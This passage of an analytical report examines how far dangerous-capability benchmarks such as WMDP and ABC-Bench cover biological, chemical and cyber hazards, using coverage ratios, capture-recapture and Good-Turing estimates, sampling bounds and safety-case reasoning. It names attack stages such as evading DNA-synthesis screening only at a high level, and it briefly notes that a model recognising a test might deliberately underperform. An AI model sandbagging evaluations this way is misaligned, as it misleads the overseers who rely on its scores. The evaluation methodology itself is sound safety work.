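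Li and colleagues' risk chain for biology starts with ideation, continues through a loop of designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and ends with release. They aimed to cover every part of it. Questions about past attacks cover ideation, and they are also the benchmark's only questions on release, because Li and colleagues thought adding more would be too risky. They name other topics for building, testing and learning, but none specifically for design.

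However, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which uses WMDP's biology questions among other tests of hazardous knowledge, places these tests mainly at the ideation and design stages. The two groups may mean different things by "design", but a reader could conclude from one group's account that WMDP hardly covers design and from the other's that design is one of the two stages it covers best. Having independent experts sort the questions by stage would expose this kind of disagreement.

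Li and colleagues excluded the most sensitive knowledge because publishing questions about it would help attackers. They asked instead about its precursors, neighbours or components. For example, research on enhancing known pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones. In chemistry, they looked for questions close to the boundary of what they considered too sensitive. They asked about the components of a cyberweapon separately.

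Only the components are strictly part of the hazard, so on the content reading WMDP's coverage is limited by design. On the performance reading, calling it a "proxy" means claiming that models which do badly on its questions also do badly on the sensitive ones. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. They ran two models before and after unlearning, and each time a model's accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence for inferring withheld scores from public scores, though two models are very few. The withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, so the result does not extend to laboratory work.

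Li and colleagues planned to use WMDP for unlearning, so they mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, whose removal from a model could hurt legitimate users. But attackers have to protect themselves too, and Ackerman and colleagues include biosafety equipment among the things an attacker must acquire. The omission was reasonable for unlearning, but it leaves a gap when evaluators use the same questions to measure the hazard.

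The cybersecurity part is deliberately uneven. Li and colleagues concentrated on the stage at which attackers find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, because they thought it was often the hardest stage and one where models might help a great deal. Someone who saw only the question counts might think the other three stages had fewer questions because of an oversight. A table therefore needs a column for the intended weight of each component.

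### ABC-Bench and steps towards harm

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a few long tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, rather than many short questions like those in WMDP. One of the paper's seven design principles is that a benchmark's tasks should together assess a chain of steps leading to harm. Evaluators could then use the results to estimate whether a model would succeed at the whole chain, although how to combine the results is a separate problem.

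In ABC-Bench's three tasks, an agent has to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join together, disguise such fragments so that a supplier's screening does not recognise them, and write code for a laboratory robot that joins fragments. Liu and colleagues state that these are not all the steps towards obtaining a hazardous sequence. SecureBio, where most of them work, calls the tasks "a slice of the risk pathway" in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. In a scheme like that of Ackerman and colleagues, all three tasks would probably fall under acquisition or production, leaving at least seven of the nine categories empty.

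Each task has up to ten versions, which differ in the prompt or in details such as the DNA sequence, but the extra versions add little coverage.

Within this slice, the evidence is much stronger than multiple-choice answers could provide. Liu and colleagues recruited experienced biologists who could also program and who spent 175 hours on the tasks. They averaged 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on screening evasion and 0.20 on the robot task. In three laboratory experiments, a person gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of the robot and details of its contents, ran the code the model wrote, and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly all three times. These results are good reason to think the robot task belongs in the cell where Liu and colleagues put it.

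The paper also reports that all eight models tested did better than the median expert on every task. That can't hold for screening evasion, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of that task. An evaluation of those three models therefore doesn't cover screening evasion, even though the benchmark includes it. A report on a particular model needs to state how many tasks the model attempted, as well as how many the benchmark contains.

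Sometimes a cell is full of tasks that every recent model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The paper found that many tasks in these benchmarks are no longer informative. Such a task still shows that a model can do it, but can't show whether the next model is more dangerous. A developer who wants to know that should count only the tasks that still separate models.

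### Lawshe's content validity ratio

An evaluator can also ask experts how much each question matters. In 1975, the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple statistic for this, the *content validity ratio*. Each expert says whether what a question tests is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If n of N experts call it essential, then

CVR = (n − N/2)/(N/2).

The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the question essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. If 10 of 12 do, it is (10 − 6)/6 = 0.67. Ackerman and colleagues had their experts make a similar judgement about an attacker's tasks instead of test questions, calling them "essential" or "preferred but not necessary".

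Every question in a benchmark can have a perfect ratio even if the benchmark leaves out most of the hazard. The benchmark in the earlier ten-step example tested four of the steps and had two irrelevant tasks about a plant enzyme. Suppose all twelve experts rate the four relevant tasks as essential and none rate the enzyme tasks that way. If the developer drops the enzyme tasks, every remaining task has a ratio of 1, but the benchmark still tests only four of the ten steps. If the developer then deleted three more tasks, the last one would still have a ratio of 1. The experts rate only the tasks they are given, so Lawshe's ratio measures how relevant those tasks are and can't show whether any steps are missing.

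The ratio can even make coverage worse if it is used carelessly. In the scheme of Ackerman and colleagues, an attacker can acquire an agent in several ways and needs only one of them, so no single way is essential. If only four of twelve experts have a particular way in mind and call a question about it essential, the ratio is (4 − 6)/6 = −0.33. A developer who keeps only questions with positive ratios would delete that question. If the same thing happens for every alternative, the benchmark will have no questions on acquisition, a step every attacker must complete. Ackerman and colleagues asked their experts to record separately whether a task applies to all pathways or only to some, which helps to prevent this.

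To look for steps the benchmark misses, evaluators can ask experts who haven't seen the questions to list what an attacker would need. They can then compare that list with the benchmark, though the list may also be incomplete.

### Shares of a question pool

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) mapped a far larger set of questions to find out how well the benchmarks that developers commonly report address the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The set contained 194,955 questions from six mostly general benchmarks. More than half the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and most of the others come from BBQ, a test of social bias. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tagged each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. The researchers then linked these tags to four risks, choosing the links themselves because the Code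 does not supply them.

The reported "coverage" is 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The CBRN figure is 3,396 tags divided by 194,955 questions, most of which are about subjects such as law, history and common sense. The calculation doesn't use a list of the steps in a CBRN attack, so it can't show what fraction of those steps the benchmarks test.

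Adding another 194,955 questions about social bias to the pool would lower the CBRN figure to about 0.9%, although the benchmarks would test as much of the hazard as before. Ackerman and colleagues' 1,361 questions touch all nine of their categories, but would make up only 0.7% of the combined pool if added to the original one. The Virology Capabilities Test would presumably score 100% if it were the whole pool, even though it covers little besides laboratory troubleshooting.

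The high figure for manipulation is misleading in the same way. Most of its 171,846 tags are for hallucination, and only 642 are for the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Gemini gave the hallucination tag to tens of thousands of ordinary factual questions in MMLU because a wrong answer to one counts as a false statement.

Even as shares of the pool, the figures are too high. Only 17 of the 3,396 tags are for CBRN capabilities. The others are for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully (1,857), lawlessness (1,353) and adaptive learning (169), none of which necessarily involves weapons. For loss of control, 813 of the 844 tags are for misalignment with human intent, and Prandi and colleagues say that these are mostly philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. A question can also have several tags, and there are more tags for tendencies alone (200,788) than there are questions,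 so adding up tags may count the same question two or three times.

It is also uncertain how well Gemini recognised CBRN questions. The researchers compared its tags with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions and found a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities, which is good. But if only 17 questions in the whole pool test CBRN capabilities, the sample had only about a one in twenty chance of including any of them. The comparison therefore shows that Gemini handles common tags well, but it is almost no evidence of how well Gemini handles the CBRN tag.

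Prandi and colleagues took five of their six benchmarks from developers' public reports. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, does not appear in those reports. They added it to see whether a newer benchmark written by experts would do better. They acknowledge that companies also run specialised evaluations, and their survey of the reports found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, which are not among the six. The 1.7% is therefore a poor guide to how much biological testing these companies do.

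Their strongest finding is that Gemini tagged no questions as being about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. If the tagging is right, these six benchmarks provide no direct evidence about those capabilities, however many questions they contain on other topics.

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a denominator better suited to a coverage claim, a list of 45 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Among three safety benchmarks, HarmBench addressed 12 of the categories, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32, or 71%. Adding irrelevant questions to a benchmark would not change these fractions, but a category counts the same whether the benchmark has one question on it or a thousand. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, found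 that such counts often overstate how deeply the benchmarks test a risk. A report that gives a coverage percentage should specify the denominator and the number of questions in each category.

### One benchmark under different threat models

A benchmark's coverage depends on the threat model, which determines which steps belong in the denominator. In the ten-step example, a beginner needs help with every step, and the benchmark tests four of them, so its coverage is 4/10. A trained microbiologist can do six steps unaided, including three of the four tested. A model could help only with the remaining four steps, and the benchmark tests one of these, so its coverage is 1/4. For someone who needs help with exactly the four tested steps, coverage is 4/4.

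Real benchmarks differ in the same way. WMDP's biology questions mainly cover transmissible agents that could cause a pandemic, while Ackerman and colleagues have so far covered only bacteria. They also think WMDP focuses more on sophisticated threats than on crude ones. In their view, crude threats deserve attention because unskilled attackers are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help, so they had people without biological training write some of their questions.

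The fraction also depends on how someone divides the hazard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI's written-answer questions address all five. Ackerman and colleagues also have separate categories for operational security and attack enhancement, which don't clearly fit any of OpenAI's stages. The same questions could therefore address all five of OpenAI's stages but at most seven of Ackerman and colleagues' nine categories.

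G42 combines two threat models in one threshold. According to the policy that Stelling and colleagues quote, a model can cross it by helping a beginner develop a weapon or by facilitating the design of new weapons with much greater potential for damage. G42 lists the same preliminary tests for both, including WMDP's biology questions and LAB-Bench, a set of molecular biology tasks. It also plans deeper tests, including laboratory experiments with human participants. But a beginner could cause harm with a well-known agent and might never need help with design, whereas design is the central step in developing a new weapon. G42 would need a separate coverage table for each threat model, because a gap in WMDP's questions on design would matter far more for the second.

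## From covering part of a hazard to covering all of it

Suppose a coverage table lists the components of a hazard, and every component has questions against it. An evaluator who concludes that the benchmark covers the whole hazard is relying on four premises:

1. Completeness: the listed components are all the components of the hazard.
2. Adequate testing: the benchmark tests each component with enough questions, good elicitation and accurate scoring.
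3. Fair sampling: the questions on each component fairly represent it.
4. No combination effects: no further danger arises only when someone puts the components together.

If one of these is false, the conclusion may be false too, however good the evidence for the other three.

Writing more questions can help show that testing was adequate and sampling was fair, but not that the benchmark covers the whole hazard. Suppose the hazard has ten steps, but the evaluator lists only nine because nobody thought of storage. Increasing the number of questions per step from 20 to 200 makes the score on each of the nine more precise and, if the writers choose well, better reflects what each step involves. But the writers work from the list, so none of the 1,800 questions will be about storage. Each question also concerns a single step, so the results can't show what happens when one model helps the same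 person through all of them.

### Arguing that a list is complete

Safety engineers have the same problem with lists, so they use structured methods rather than relying on whatever comes to mind. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, which spread from the aerospace and car industries to hospitals, a team with varied expertise maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. It then scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily someone would notice it. In the *structured what-if technique*, a facilitator goes through the steps and asks what would happen if, say, a clinic never received its list of patients.

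Both methods produce long lists of risks, but the lists differ. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tried both on a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The what-if workshop listed 61 risks and the failure analysis 72, and each missed more than half of what the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the risks the service already knew about from investigating incidents and interviewing staff. One workshop lasted two hours and the other six, so time may explain some of the difference. Potts and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on either method alone for a comprehensive picture.

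A second team adds little if it overlooks the same problems as the first. Two teams separately analysed how their hospitals used two antibiotics. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared the teams' results with three years of incident records. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the records, which neither team had listed.

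Incident records exposed that gap, but evaluators have few biological attacks to learn from. Evaluators of cyber capabilities have more incidents to study, because break-ins are common and victims often publish what happened. But even a long record contains only what attackers have done so far, mostly without help from the model being tested.

Engineers who defend a safety argument also search for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For a list of ways to acquire a pathogen, a defeater would be a way the list omits. People who didn't write the list should do the search, and each omission they find should be added to the list or excluded with a written reason. If they find none, how convincing that is depends on how hard they searched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks aren't necessarily low when red teams, who search a model for weaknesses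 and ways to misuse it, find none. Red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

Evaluators who use several structured methods, independent teams, incident records and a serious search for defeaters can have good reason to be confident that a list of steps is complete. They still have no proof, because a step that none of them thought of would not appear in any of their results.

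### Estimating how many steps are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish they catch, releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. An evaluator can do the same with two lists. Suppose two teams independently list the steps of a hazard. Team A lists 40, team B lists 30, and 24 steps are on both lists. Team B therefore found 24 of team A's 40 steps, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the steps there are, its 30 steps are 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general,

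estimated total = (A's steps × B's steps) / (steps in common) = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different steps, so about four are missing. Statisticians call this method *capture-recapture*, and the formula is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) uses a more elaborate version to estimate deaths in the Gaza conflict from incomplete lists.

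The estimate is rough. The Chapman estimator, a correction for small samples that *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) works through, gives 41 × 31 / 25 − 1 ≈ 49.8 here, with a 95% interval from 44.5 to 55.2. Since the teams have already found 46 steps, that interval implies that between zero and nine are missing. Two lists are also very few. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), people who use the method to decide when to stop inspecting software need at least four inspectors for a suitable estimate.

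Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same step. In the warfarin study, the two researchers who matched the lists began with a kappa of only 0.48, partly because some risks overlapped without matching fully. The researchers did not estimate the total number of risks, but their counts allow a rough estimate. At most 30 of the 61 risks from the what-if workshop matched any of the 72 from the other workshop, so the estimated total is at least 61 × 72 / 30 ≈ 146, while the two workshops found about 103 between them.

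The formula assumes that the lists are independent, so the estimate will be too low if the teams think alike. Suppose the hazard has 80 steps, of which 50 are familiar to any trained microbiologist and 30 would occur to none. Team A finds 80% of the familiar steps, which is 40, and team B finds 60%, which is 30. They will have about 24 steps in common (0.8 × 0.6 × 50). These are the same numbers as before, so the estimate is again 50. The two lists together cover 46 steps, so only four appear to be missing, when 34 are. The omitted doses in the hospital study were a gap of this kind.

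Choosing teams with different backgrounds can make the estimate too high. Microbiologists and detectives might list few of the same steps even if together they found nearly every step. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for pairs of lists that resemble each other, but the usual models still assume no interaction among all the lists. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep looking when the estimated gap is large, but only weak reason to stop when it is small.

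The method could take little effort to apply to a hazard. Ackerman and colleagues had ten biosecurity experts comment on one draft, which produces a single list. If the experts had written separate lists before seeing the draft or each other's work, the researchers could have reported an estimate of what was missing.

### Estimating the chance of something new

Some missing steps matter more than others. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that ten software defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen. A count of missing defects ignores this difference. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, instead estimates the probability that the next case will be of a kind not yet seen. If a sample contains n cases, and f₁ kinds occur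 in it exactly once, the estimate is f₁/n.

Suppose a teaching laboratory sorts 200 failed experiments by cause, and 12 causes occur exactly once. The chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 12/200, or 6%. A cause that appears only once could easily have been missed, so a sample with many such causes probably missed many others.

The estimate assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the distribution the evaluator cares about. It also needs a rule for deciding whether two cases are of the same kind, and this rule can determine the result. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied Good–Turing methods to data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 categories by sensor tilt and movement intensity, the share of poorly represented cases rose. An evaluator could therefore make a test look more complete by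 using broader categories.

Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n). For 200 failures and 95% confidence, this limit is 36 percentage points, so the true figure could be as high as 42%. Lowering the limit below four points takes about 16,100 cases. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the typical error is smaller.

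Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend the plain estimate as an upper bound for deciding when to release software, because its average is never below the true value. But in their simulation of 25 reports on 20 equally common bugs, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who needs to be confident that the risk is below some limit can't use a figure that is too low almost half the time.

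In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a proper bound on the chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure. Developers can check the bound after every test and use it to decide when to stop. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. They warn that the method ignores how bad a failure is, so it can't address one that is very unlikely but catastrophic. Most dangerous-capability evaluations are about failures like that.

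No published evaluation of dangerous capabilities appears to use either capture-recapture or Good–Turing estimates. The work applying them to AI systems concerns ordinary failures, such as mistakes by coding agents. Good–Turing should be used with caution here because the steps of an attack aren't random draws. An attacker looks for a route that works, and may pick one that would almost never turn up in a sample of ordinary use.

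### Choosing questions within a component

To judge whether the sampling is fair, the evaluator has to look at how the benchmark's writers chose their questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set that the writers could have used. *Random sampling* means defining the larger set and drawing questions from it at random. *Stratified sampling* means first dividing the set into groups, or strata, and then drawing at random within each. *Convenience sampling* means using whatever is easy to get, such as an existing exam.

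Suppose faulty incubators cause 2% of culture failures. A random sample of 50 failures has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of these. The evaluator can make sure the benchmark includes some by treating them as a separate stratum and drawing five cases from it, but then has to give those five cases less weight when calculating an overall score.

A convenience sample can differ from the full set in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger ones. A virology benchmark that took its questions from online forums would similarly contain failures that puzzled someone enough to post about them, and few that people were ashamed of or never noticed.

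Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, which only a minority of published benchmarks use. Both methods require a set of cases to sample from. Nobody has a list of all the ways a virus culture can fail, but an evaluator could sample failures at random from the records of several teaching laboratories and limit the claim to the kinds of failure that happen there.

### What no successes in sixty questions can show

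Random sampling also lets an evaluator calculate what a result implies. If a model gets all 60 of 60 independent questions wrong, its true success rate on such questions may not be zero. If that rate were p, the chance of 60 failures would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 5%. The *rule of three* approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of questions, which here gives 3/60 = 5%.

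The bound falls slowly as the test grows. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer. For rarer events, a clean result barely helps to tell one rate from another. A model whose true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 1,000 is 77% as likely to give none in 520 prompts as a model whose rate is 1 in 2,000.

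The bound applies only to the domain the questions came from. If the 60 questions cover four of a hazard's ten equally weighted steps, the model's success rate over the whole hazard could be as high as 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 1 = 62%.

Inaccurate scoring weakens the bound too. If a grader recognises only half of the correct answers and finds none in 60, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 10% instead of 5%.

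The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the 60 questions are five versions of each of 12 basic questions. If a model that fails one version always fails the other four, the 60 results contain no more information than 12, and the upper bound rises from 5% to 22%. If the results are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 60 questions count as 20 independent ones, and the bound is about 14%.

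The evaluator can't estimate ρ from 60 failures, because identical results don't show which questions models tend to get right or wrong together. The estimate has to come from other models that answered some of the questions correctly, or from how the writers produced the test. Suppose a weak model failed every version of ABC-Bench's three tasks. If models always passed or failed all versions of a task together, these failures would amount to only three independent results, and the upper bound on the model's success rate would be 63%.

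Questions on different subjects can also be related. Kaur notes that a model that recognises a test may follow a single strategy throughout. All 60 wrong answers could then result from one decision to do badly.

### Dangers that appear only in combination

The same scores on separate steps are compatible with very different success rates on the whole process. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten steps. If its successes are independent, it will get a person through all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If its failures always happen on the same attempts, the figure is 90%, and if no two failures happen on the same attempt, it is zero. Asking more questions about single steps can't narrow this range, because the figure depends on how results on different steps are correlated. It could even exceed 90%, since a model that has already discussed the earlier steps may give better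 advice on the later ones.

A model can help an attacker in ways that span several steps, such as noticing that a shortcut taken early will ruin something later. To test for this, evaluators can have people go through the whole process with the model's help, using a harmless substitute for the dangerous material. This is more practical than adding a task for each combination of steps, because ten steps can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

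If everyone in a test of the whole process gets stuck at the second step, the evaluator learns nothing about the remaining eight. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the same problem in software, where a bug that stops a program also hides any bugs behind it. They argue that the hidden bugs can't affect more users than get past that point, so their estimate still holds for the program in its current state. Once someone repairs the first bug, the old estimate no longer applies. Similarly, an attacker who gets past the second step with a colleague's help would reach steps that the evaluator never observed. Evaluators can learn more about the later steps by starting some tests halfway through, with the earlier steps already done.

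### Whether full coverage is an impossible standard

Nobody can prove that a list of steps is complete or rule out every effect of combining them. An evaluator could therefore object that if full coverage requires both, no benchmark will ever achieve it for a real hazard, so asking for it is pointless.

People who test AI models already face this problem. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that AI red-teaming mainly aims for a comprehensive view of a model's "harm surface". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that red teams seem aware they won't explore all of it. In every case study it examined, red teams still found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

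The objection is right about proof, but a report can make a smaller claim. For example, it could claim that a benchmark fairly represents all 27 elements in Ackerman and colleagues' breakdown of bacterial attacks. This claim needs evidence of adequate testing and fair sampling. It doesn't need the completeness premise, because it is only about the elements on the list, and it doesn't cover combinations of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka include this kind of narrowing in their procedure for validating a benchmark. When the evidence for a condition is weak, researchers restrict the inference to match and validate it again.

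However, an attacker doesn't have to keep to the list. A developer who releases a model because it did badly on all 27 elements is assuming that there is little danger outside them, even if the report doesn't assume this. The assumption may be reasonable, but the developer should state it and give evidence for it, such as how many teams wrote lists independently and how far those lists agreed. A claim limited to a list is also worth very little if the developer writes the list after the test, since any benchmark fully covers a list of the things it tests.

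### When a coverage claim lapses

A coverage claim describes a hazard as it was on a particular date. Suppose a benchmark tests all ten steps of a hazard, and then someone publishes a technique that opens a second route with three new steps. Coverage falls from 10/10 to 10/13, even though the benchmark hasn't changed.

New tools undermine other premises. If a developer connects a model to a laboratory robot, the earlier testing is no longer adequate because it doesn't show what the model can now do at each step. The model may also be able to carry out several steps in a row that a person previously had to connect, which creates new combination effects.

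Evaluators can sometimes adjust old results when the mix of tasks changes. Li, Hays and colleagues do this by multiplying each result by the ratio of its task's frequency in real use to its frequency in the test. They need to know that ratio, and no reweighting can add a route that the test left out.

Some hospitals repeat their hazard analysis when something changes. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* followed eight completed analyses in hospital care for children and adolescents. Four were about new processes, three were about recent changes to existing ones, and one came after a reported adverse event. A developer could similarly state in advance which events would end a coverage claim, such as access to a new tool, a newly published technique, or an incident that doesn't fit any listed component.

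Stelling and colleagues recommend something similar for safety policies. When open-ended red-teaming uncovers a new risk or route to harm, they want the developer to redo its risk modeling for the other areas affected. They gave NVIDIA only 10% on this because its policy uses red-team findings only for hazards it had already specified. Under such a policy, a red team could find a new route to harm without the developer having to revise its list of hazards.

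## What low scores and high scores can show about a capability

A test *rules out* a capability when it gives strong evidence that a model lacks it, and *rules in* a capability when it gives strong evidence that a model has it. Coextension on the performance reading means that exactly the models that pass have the capability, so it requires a test that does both. Few tests do both well. A test that nearly every capable model passes is usually easy enough for many incapable models to pass too, so it can help rule a capability out but not in.

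### A threshold on an easy test

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), gives an invented example in which a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. The threat model is a small group with no more than undergraduate science training and about $15,000, trying to make a highly dangerous pathogen. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has this ability, so further testing is needed.

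A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that the model has it, because the test is much easier than the task it stands for. A model that can't recognise the cause of a failure in a short list is unlikely to work it out from a beginner's muddled description. But even a model that chooses correctly may need the list to do so, or may be unable to explain the remedy to someone with no lab experience.

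McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state whether they chose their score thresholds before or after running the test. A developer that already knows its model scored 58% can easily find a reason to put the threshold at 60%.

The hypothetical developer admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most attackers would not use, which can make a failing score misleading. A model that answers 75% of the relevant questions and 20% of the others correctly scores 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 20 = 58.5%. The developer would count this as a fail and rule out an ability that the model shows on most of the relevant questions. Scoring the relevant questions separately would avoid this.

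Undergraduates' average score is also an imperfect threshold for deciding whether a model could help them. Suppose all the undergraduates answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly and a model answers 55 correctly. The model's correct answers could include all 40 questions the undergraduates get wrong, which are the ones they would need help with. Comparing the answers question by question would show whether they do.

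### Necessary steps, alternative routes and chains

A low score can rule out a capability even if the benchmark covers only a small part of the hazard. If every route to the harm goes through one step that a person can't do alone, a model that can't help with that step can't enable that person to cause the harm. The evaluator needs to test only that step, but has to test it well. The developer in McCaslin and colleagues' example relies partly on this reasoning, since its consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step.

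A harm is harder to rule out when there are several routes to it. Suppose a person can acquire a pathogen in three ways and then has to grow it. A model that can't help with growing the pathogen fails on every route, but one that can't help with a particular way of acquiring it may still help with the other two. To rule out the harm at the acquisition stage, the evaluator has to show that the model fails at all three and know that there isn't a fourth. The evaluator therefore needs a complete list of routes, even when they don't need to cover every step.

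Low success rates on single routes can also combine into a higher overall chance of success. If a model has a 20% chance of getting someone through each of three routes, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Repeated attempts raise the chance in the same way. A person who can recognise success and try a step five times, with an independent 20% chance each time, has a 67% chance of completing it.

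A model's failure at a necessary step also doesn't show whether it could help people who can do that step without it. A trained microbiologist might grow the pathogen herself and use the model for everything else. The evaluator could conclude that the model can't take a beginner through the whole process, but couldn't rule out that it makes the harm easier for someone more skilled.

High scores on separate steps are not enough to establish that a person can complete the whole process. If a process has five independent steps and a person succeeds at each 80% of the time, they will complete all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If they notice each failure and can try each step twice, their success rate rises to 96% per step and 82% for the whole process. A test of the whole process therefore has to give people realistic opportunities to notice and correct mistakes.

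### How far a pass or a fail should change an estimate

Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a dangerous capability, and that 95% of those models pass a benchmark and 60% of the others fail it.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20 capable models | 19 | 1 |
| 80 incapable models | 32 | 48 |
| All 100 models | 51 | 49 |
| Share that are capable | 37% | 2% |

Before the test, the chance that a given model has the capability is 20%. A pass raises it to 19/51, or about 37%, and a fail lowers it to 1/49, or about 2%. Even after a pass, the model probably lacks the capability, because more incapable models than capable ones pass. A capable model is only about 2.4 times as likely to pass as an incapable one (0.95/0.40), whereas an incapable model is 12 times as likely to fail as a capable one (0.60/0.05).

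A harder test can instead be better for ruling a capability in than for ruling it out. If only 10 of the 20 capable models pass, along with 2 of the 80 others, a model that passes has a 10/12, or 83%, chance of being capable. A model that fails still has a 10/88, or 11%, chance, so a fail gives little reassurance. A developer who wants to do both will therefore usually need two tests, or two thresholds on one test with an inconclusive range between them.

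The 2% chance that a model has the capability despite failing the test depends partly on the starting estimate. If 60 of every 100 models had the capability, the chance would be 11%, so a fail becomes less reassuring as the capability becomes more common. The chance also depends on how many capable models pass. If only 12 of the 20 capable models passed because of poor prompting, eight would fail, and the chance would rise from 2% to 8/56, or 14%. Evaluators seldom know these pass rates, and to estimate them they need models whose performance they have observed outside the test.

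An easy test stops being useful once every new model passes it. The developer then has no low score to rely on, and a high score is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The developer must either run a harder test or act as if the model has the capability.

### What ruling out has to assume

Developers can set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides safety cases into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. In an *inability* case, the developer claims that a model can't do something harmful, usually with low scores as evidence. To connect the two, the developer has to argue that the harmful task is harder than the test or requires the ability it measures, that elicitation was adequate, that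 the model didn't deliberately underperform, and that the scoring was sound.

Tasks that are easier for people may not be easier for models. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, beat human experts on virology troubleshooting questions but not at finding mistakes in protocols. A model might also fail a test that beginners find simple and still give useful advice on a harder problem. Evaluators can support the assumption that a test is easier for models by showing that models that succeed on realistic, difficult tasks also pass it.

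A grader that rejects correct answers can make a capable model fail, and one that accepts wrong answers can make an incapable model pass. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to report whether they compared an automated grader with human graders or other automated graders. Training on the test questions gives a model an advantage, which makes a pass less convincing and a failure more convincing.

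### Elicitation

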